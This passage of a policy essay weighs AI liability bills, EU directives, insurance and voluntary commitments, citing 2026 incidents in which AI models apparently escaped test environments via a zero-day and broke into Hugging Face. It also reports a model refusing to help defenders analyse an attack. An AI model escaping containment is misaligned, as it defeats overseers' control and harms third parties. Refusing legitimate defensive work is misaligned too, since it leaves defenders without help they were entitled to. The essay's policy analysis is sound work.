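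Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks repeated incidents may supply the missing knowledge. The first company whose model did this could say it did not know the model was capable of it, but after several such incidents no company can. That argument should work well in a negligence suit, where a court asks whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. It is weaker in a criminal case, because a company that knows its models sometimes escape from tests knows of a risk, but not necessarily that one of them is inside a particular company's computers. It would be much stronger against a company whose staff saw an intrusion happening and let it continue.

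The hacking law also lets victims sue for damages, but only when someone has violated it, and since 2001 it has expressly excluded suits over negligently designed software. Ohm asked Congress to amend it so that victims could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. He also thought existing law could help, since state courts can adapt old tort principles to new situations and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

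Hawley, who chaired the hearing, announced a bill the next day with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Whoever runs the agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage. Both could face criminal charges and civil claims, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

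Developers of leading models test them for hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is the usual question in negligence. Negligence is a sensible basis for compensation but a harsh one for prison, because criminal law seldom jails people for something they merely should have known.

### What the other measures would cover

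The SAFE AI Act fits the Hugging Face case more closely. Jacobs is sponsoring it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. On that description, a victim would not need to show that anyone at the company wanted the attack. Misuse by a criminal seems to fall outside the clause, because the model is then doing what its user intends. The sponsors also want civil penalties for companies that break the Act's safety rules, but these normally go to the government, not to victims.

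Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a narrower bill, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws.

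The AI LEAD Act might not help Hugging Face, even though it covers financial losses. Liability under the bill depends on whether the product was defective, or could have had a safer design, "at the time of sale or distribution". One of the models in the break-in was unreleased, so OpenAI could argue that there had been no sale or distribution. Lawmakers wrote the bill with finished products in mind, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

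The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software and AI systems. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or lost data that they do not use for work. A company such as Hugging Face could not claim, and neither could a person who had lost only money. The directive also exempts free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

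The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, once a victim had shown fault, presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses renewed calls for such a law with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, and notes that the debate now extends to harm done during testing.

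| Measure | When the developer would pay | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking by its agent | Announced on 1 October; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Its model took unintended action against a third party | Discussion draft, released on 2 December |
| CLAIM Act | Its agent harmed a third party | Draft, released on 7 October |
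| AI LEAD Act | It was careless, broke an express promise or sold a defective product | Introduced in September 2025 and sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect injured a person or damaged private property | Adopted; covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | It was at fault, with easier proof for the victim | Withdrawn in 2025 |

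Reports differ on whether Hawley and Murphy had already introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

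### When the harm is larger than the company

None of these rules can make a company pay more than it has. In a hypothetical case, a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million. A $60 million precaution would remove the risk, so it is worth taking. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million, and it saves an average of $40 million by skipping the precaution.

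Strict liability doesn't change this result, because the developer goes bankrupt at the same point under either rule. The largest AI developers are worth far more than $20 billion, so they would have a better incentive to prevent a loss of this size. But smaller developers can also build dangerous models, and a bigger disaster would cost more than even the largest company could pay.

One remedy is compulsory insurance. If the law required $100 billion of cover, an insurer that charged only the expected cost would set a premium of $100 million. A developer that took the precaution would avoid that premium and come out $40 million ahead. This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place, and if the cover is large enough. With $30 billion of cover, the developer would face a $30 million premium and $20 million in expected losses of its own. That total of $50 million is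 less than the $60 million cost of the precaution, so the developer would still skip it.

Insurers would struggle to provide $100 billion in coverage for a risk with no history of losses to base prices on, especially since one failure could affect many customers at once. American nuclear power has a similar problem. Federal law makes plant operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool, but it also caps their total liability, so victims or taxpayers would bear any costs above the cap.

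Weil's remedy is for courts to award extra damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor incident that costs $10 million. The developer's limited means leave $80 million of the expected harm from the disaster uncovered. To offset this, a court would add $800 million to the damages for the minor incident, which the developer could pay. Skipping the precaution would then cost the developer about $101 million on average, so it would spend the $60 million.

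The court would have difficulty estimating the chance of a disaster that has not happened. If it thought the chance was 1 in 10,000, the extra damages would fall to $80 million. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. The award in the example is 80 times the compensation, so Weil's proposal would need a substantial change in the law. The proposal also depends on a smaller incident coming first. If a model's first serious failure is the disaster itself, no court will have had the chance to impose the extra damages. Congress would need to address that risk with rules that apply before release, such as the government testing in the SAFE AI Act.

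## The case for voluntary commitments instead of liability

A company can promise to change its practices within weeks, while a lawsuit can begin only after the harm has happened and may take years. Six leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026, and by early December they had agreed to carry out the first of them by the end of the year. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after becoming law.

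Voluntary commitments are also easier to revise than statutes. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative proposals in an earlier House report on AI. A 2024 law on how companies must isolate a hacking test might have assumed much weaker models than the ones that escaped in 2026.

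The Trump administration shares this outlook. The vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the September accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left questions unanswered. Trump told reporters that the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. That argument also weakens the case for the accord, which relies on outside auditors. The Internet Security Alliance had raised similar doubts about regulating ordinary software in its reply to Easterly.

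### How liability could backfire

Software companies say they will not share information about vulnerabilities if it can be used against them in court. Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser at the Federal Communications Commission, explains their reasoning in *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* (Tews, 2026). A company that admits to a flaw risks being sued by customers, shareholders, and perhaps a state attorney general. Since 2015, a federal law has therefore protected companies that share information about cyber threats. Swarztrauber also gives the skeptic's reply that a protected company may think, "As long as I go to confession, I can keep sinning."

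Both sides have a point, but Congress can protect a company's disclosure of a flaw and still hold the company liable for the flaw. American rules of evidence already do something similar. If a company repairs a product after an accident, the victim generally cannot use the repair to prove negligence, but can still prove it with other evidence.

The worry applies to AI too. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and now faces a class action over it in a California court. Hugging Face's own security team was investigating, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the break-in secret. If a company's model did something alarming that nobody else had noticed, the company could more easily stay silent, and fear of a lawsuit would give it another reason to.

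Vague liability also favors large companies, which can pay lawyers to work out what "reasonable" means and can survive a wrong guess. In 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that a California bill on the largest AI models would "stifle our open-source community". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. But the law is also unclear without a new liability statute. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is uncertain which laws apply to harm from chatbots. A statute with a well-written safe harbor could give small developers more certainty than they have now.

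The open-source problem is harder to solve for AI than for ordinary software. The White House's 2023 strategy would have spared volunteers who write open-source components from liability, but many of the most capable downloadable models come from companies with commercial aims. If developers had to pay for harm that strangers caused with copies outside the developers' control, American companies might stop releasing such models, while Chinese developers, whom American courts can seldom reach, kept releasing theirs. This is a strong objection to strict liability for misuse, but a much weaker one to a negligence rule for test environments, which a developer controls whether or not it later releases the model.

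Liability could also make models less useful to defenders. Swarztrauber says that when Hugging Face's security team asked an American model to help analyze the attack, the model's safeguards made it refuse, so the team used a Chinese open model instead. A developer that had to pay for attacks its models assisted, but earned nothing extra for attacks they helped stop, would have reason to make its models refuse more often.

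### What CISA's pledge achieved

Easterly herself tried the voluntary approach with software makers. CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 companies. The pledge had 200 signers by August, according to This Week Health's *Easterly* (2024), and more than 250 by the time Easterly left CISA in January 2025. The signers, all makers of business software or online services, promised a good-faith effort to make measurable progress toward seven goals within a year.

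| Goal | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| More customers using multifactor authentication | Only with the company's figures |
| Fewer default passwords | Yes, by examining the products |
| Fewer vulnerabilities of at least one whole class | Partly, from the flaws on public record |
| More customers installing patches | Mostly with the company's figures |
| A policy that lets outsiders look for flaws and report them | Yes, because the company must publish it |
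| Prompt and accurate public records of flaws | Partly, since unreported flaws stay hidden |
| Better evidence for customers of intrusions | Yes, by using the products |

CISA encouraged signers to publish their progress but appointed nobody to verify it. The pledge was not legally binding, and a company that made no progress only had to tell CISA what it had tried and what had got in the way.

Amazon's cloud business, one of the signers, provides an example of both the value and the limits of these reports. It said that between April and October 2024 more than 750,000 of its customers' root users, who have full control of an account, had turned on multifactor authentication. That is an improvement, because a stolen password alone no longer opens those accounts. But the figure does not show how many root users still lacked the protection or whether the pledge caused the change. Amazon had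 announced in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed, that it would start requiring multifactor authentication for root users.

The same difficulty affects the whole program, because companies that already planned to improve had the most reason to sign, and each could choose which products and measures to write about. Finding the pledge's effect would require comparing signers with similar companies that did not sign, on the same measures. CISA does not appear to have published such a comparison, or even a count of how many signers met each goal.

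Signing the pledge did not guarantee safe products either. Ivanti, another signer, sells equipment that lets employees connect to their company's network remotely. In January 2025 it disclosed that attackers were exploiting a memory-safety error in that equipment, the kind of flaw Easterly most wanted to eliminate. This does not prove that Ivanti broke its pledge, because it had promised progress, not a flawless product. But the pledge provided no compensation to the customers whose networks the attackers entered.

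Soon after leaving CISA, where he helped lead Secure by Design, Jack Cable reviewed the pledge's first year in a talk summarized in *The Product Security Imperative* (Cable, 2025). He argued that liability should shift from users to manufacturers because the industry was still shipping types of flaw it had known how to prevent for decades. His support for liability is more telling because he had good reason to want the pledge to look successful.

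The program also lost most of its momentum after Easterly left. Two more of its leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025, and CISA lost about a third of its staff that year. In June, Trump dropped the Biden administration's requirement that federal software vendors submit evidence of their development practices. A voluntary program can start within weeks, but it can fade as quickly when officials lose interest. They would find a statute much harder to abandon, though it takes longer to pass.

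### What AI companies have promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more joined later. They agreed, among other things, to have both their own staff and outsiders test their systems' security before release. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted at the time that the commitments mentioning particular systems applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Those commitments therefore covered no existing product when they were signed, but they applied to more models as the companies released stronger ones.

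Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 companies in 2025 on what each had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of them scored zero on it. Some may have had good security and kept the details private, so a low score does not prove a broken promise. But if nobody outside a company can tell whether it has kept a promise, its customers are in the same position as Easterly's software buyers.

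Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, adopt controls against hacking by the models, hire independent auditors and have a board committee review the results. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start".

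*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

These deadlines make it possible to catch a company that does nothing. But each company writes its own minimum standards, and it can hire an auditor a month before those standards exist. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so all six companies could meet every deadline of their own before anyone knows whether their controls work.

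A company that breaks its word faces no penalty under the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding". It could still lose customers and employees, and the Federal Trade Commission can act if its false claims about its practices mislead consumers. Investors can also sue over some misleading statements. But each of these depends on the company having said something definite and untrue, and it is hard to prove that a company did not "aim to" hold a meeting.

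### Making promises enforceable

Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer, accepts voluntary commitments as a beginning but wants independent oversight with legal force. He was considering better promises than the accord's. Shortly before the Council on Foreign Relations published *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and let them publish their findings with few redactions.

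Nguyen worries that evaluators may not be independent enough to use that freedom. AI companies often pay the organizations that review them, and hire away their staff with better salaries and shares. He wants the companies to disclose these arrangements and fund evaluators through a separate nonprofit. He also wants Congress to authorize a self-regulatory organization that could certify evaluators and set and enforce rules for AI companies.

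The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can fine securities brokers or expel them from the business. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). It would keep much of the appeal of voluntary commitments, since people who know the technology could revise the rules without waiting for Congress. Companies also could not simply ignore a bad report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. Someone must also have the power to make companies fix what the testers find.

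Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks that even regulation is not enough and that reducing the risk also requires "robust legal liability". The fines a regulator collects seldom reach the victims.

### Old security standards and new incidents

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) attributes the year's break-ins to faulty test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, not to models outsmarting their developers. In Thallam's view, cybersecurity standards that were already years old would have prevented the failures. Thallam suggests that Congress could respond with a law requiring companies to report incidents.

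Thallam's argument holds if those standards called for running the test on computers with no physical route to the internet, or for monitoring that would have stopped it in time. Swarztrauber says that OpenAI's models escaped by finding a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. No standard could have told OpenAI to patch it, but security engineers have long assumed that any single barrier may fail, and so put others behind it. Without a physical route to the internet, the models could have broken out of their software enclosure and still not reached Hugging Face.

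Accident reports often teach an industry about dangers it did not know. If Thallam is right, the industry already knew the remedy in this case, so a reporting law would be useful mainly for showing which companies had neglected it and letting the others check their own test environments before the same thing happened to them.

The argument also helps people who want to sue. A developer accused of negligence can say that the technology is too new for anyone to know what care requires, but that defense is much weaker if the relevant precautions were published years earlier. A usable standard of care may already exist, at least for faulty test environments. Thallam's evidence weakens the case for relying on promises too, because companies were free to follow those standards before the break-ins.

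### Rules without new lawsuits

Congress could require reporting, audits or safety standards without giving victims any new right to sue. A 2022 law already requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to CISA. P'ng (2025) argues in *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace* that the law falls short and that the country needs a comprehensive mandate. To address companies' fear of incriminating themselves, the 2022 law keeps the reports out of court, but victims can still sue over the incident if they have other evidence. Congress could offer AI companies the same terms.

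OpenAI supports binding rules of this kind. It has backed a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026 it published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint that cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. OpenAI wants governments to enact safety and security requirements, test models before release and support independent assessments. It would require developers, the services that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

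The blueprint opens with three aims, which are transparency and accountability for developers, help for cyber defenders, and managing the pace of development. Liability is not among them. Giving users duties too is reasonable, because only they can protect their own passwords and settings. But Easterly's original complaint was that the industry had left too much of the work to users. A duty for everyone may not settle who pays when a developer's mistake harms a user who did everything right.

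Mandatory standards would also affect lawsuits, whether or not Congress intended it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies define hazard levels for AI models, each with required safeguards, and that independent examiners work inside the companies. It also points out that courts face more uncertainty about who is liable when there are no common standards. A company that ignored a required safeguard would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

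The government can also make safety a condition of its purchases, as Easterly urged. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that officials work with leading AI companies on a security baseline for the software that federal agencies buy, and raise that baseline as threats grow. A promise in a government contract has consequences that a pledge lacks. Under the False Claims Act, a vendor that knowingly lies about its security to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. However, most of that money goes to the government, and the law doesn't threaten companies that don't sell to it.

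Easterly wanted to use pledges, purchasing rules and liability together, and she kept asking for a liability law while promoting the pledge. The combination makes sense because each method reaches companies that another misses. A pledge lets willing companies try practices, and purchasing rules reward vendors that want federal contracts. Liability applies to companies that respond to neither, and is the only one of the three that compensates victims.

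Liability can also discourage voluntary commitments. If plaintiffs could use every public promise as evidence of what a company owed them, its lawyers would advise it to promise less. A safe harbor like the one Easterly proposed would give the company a reason to promise more, as long as it could prove that it had kept its promises.
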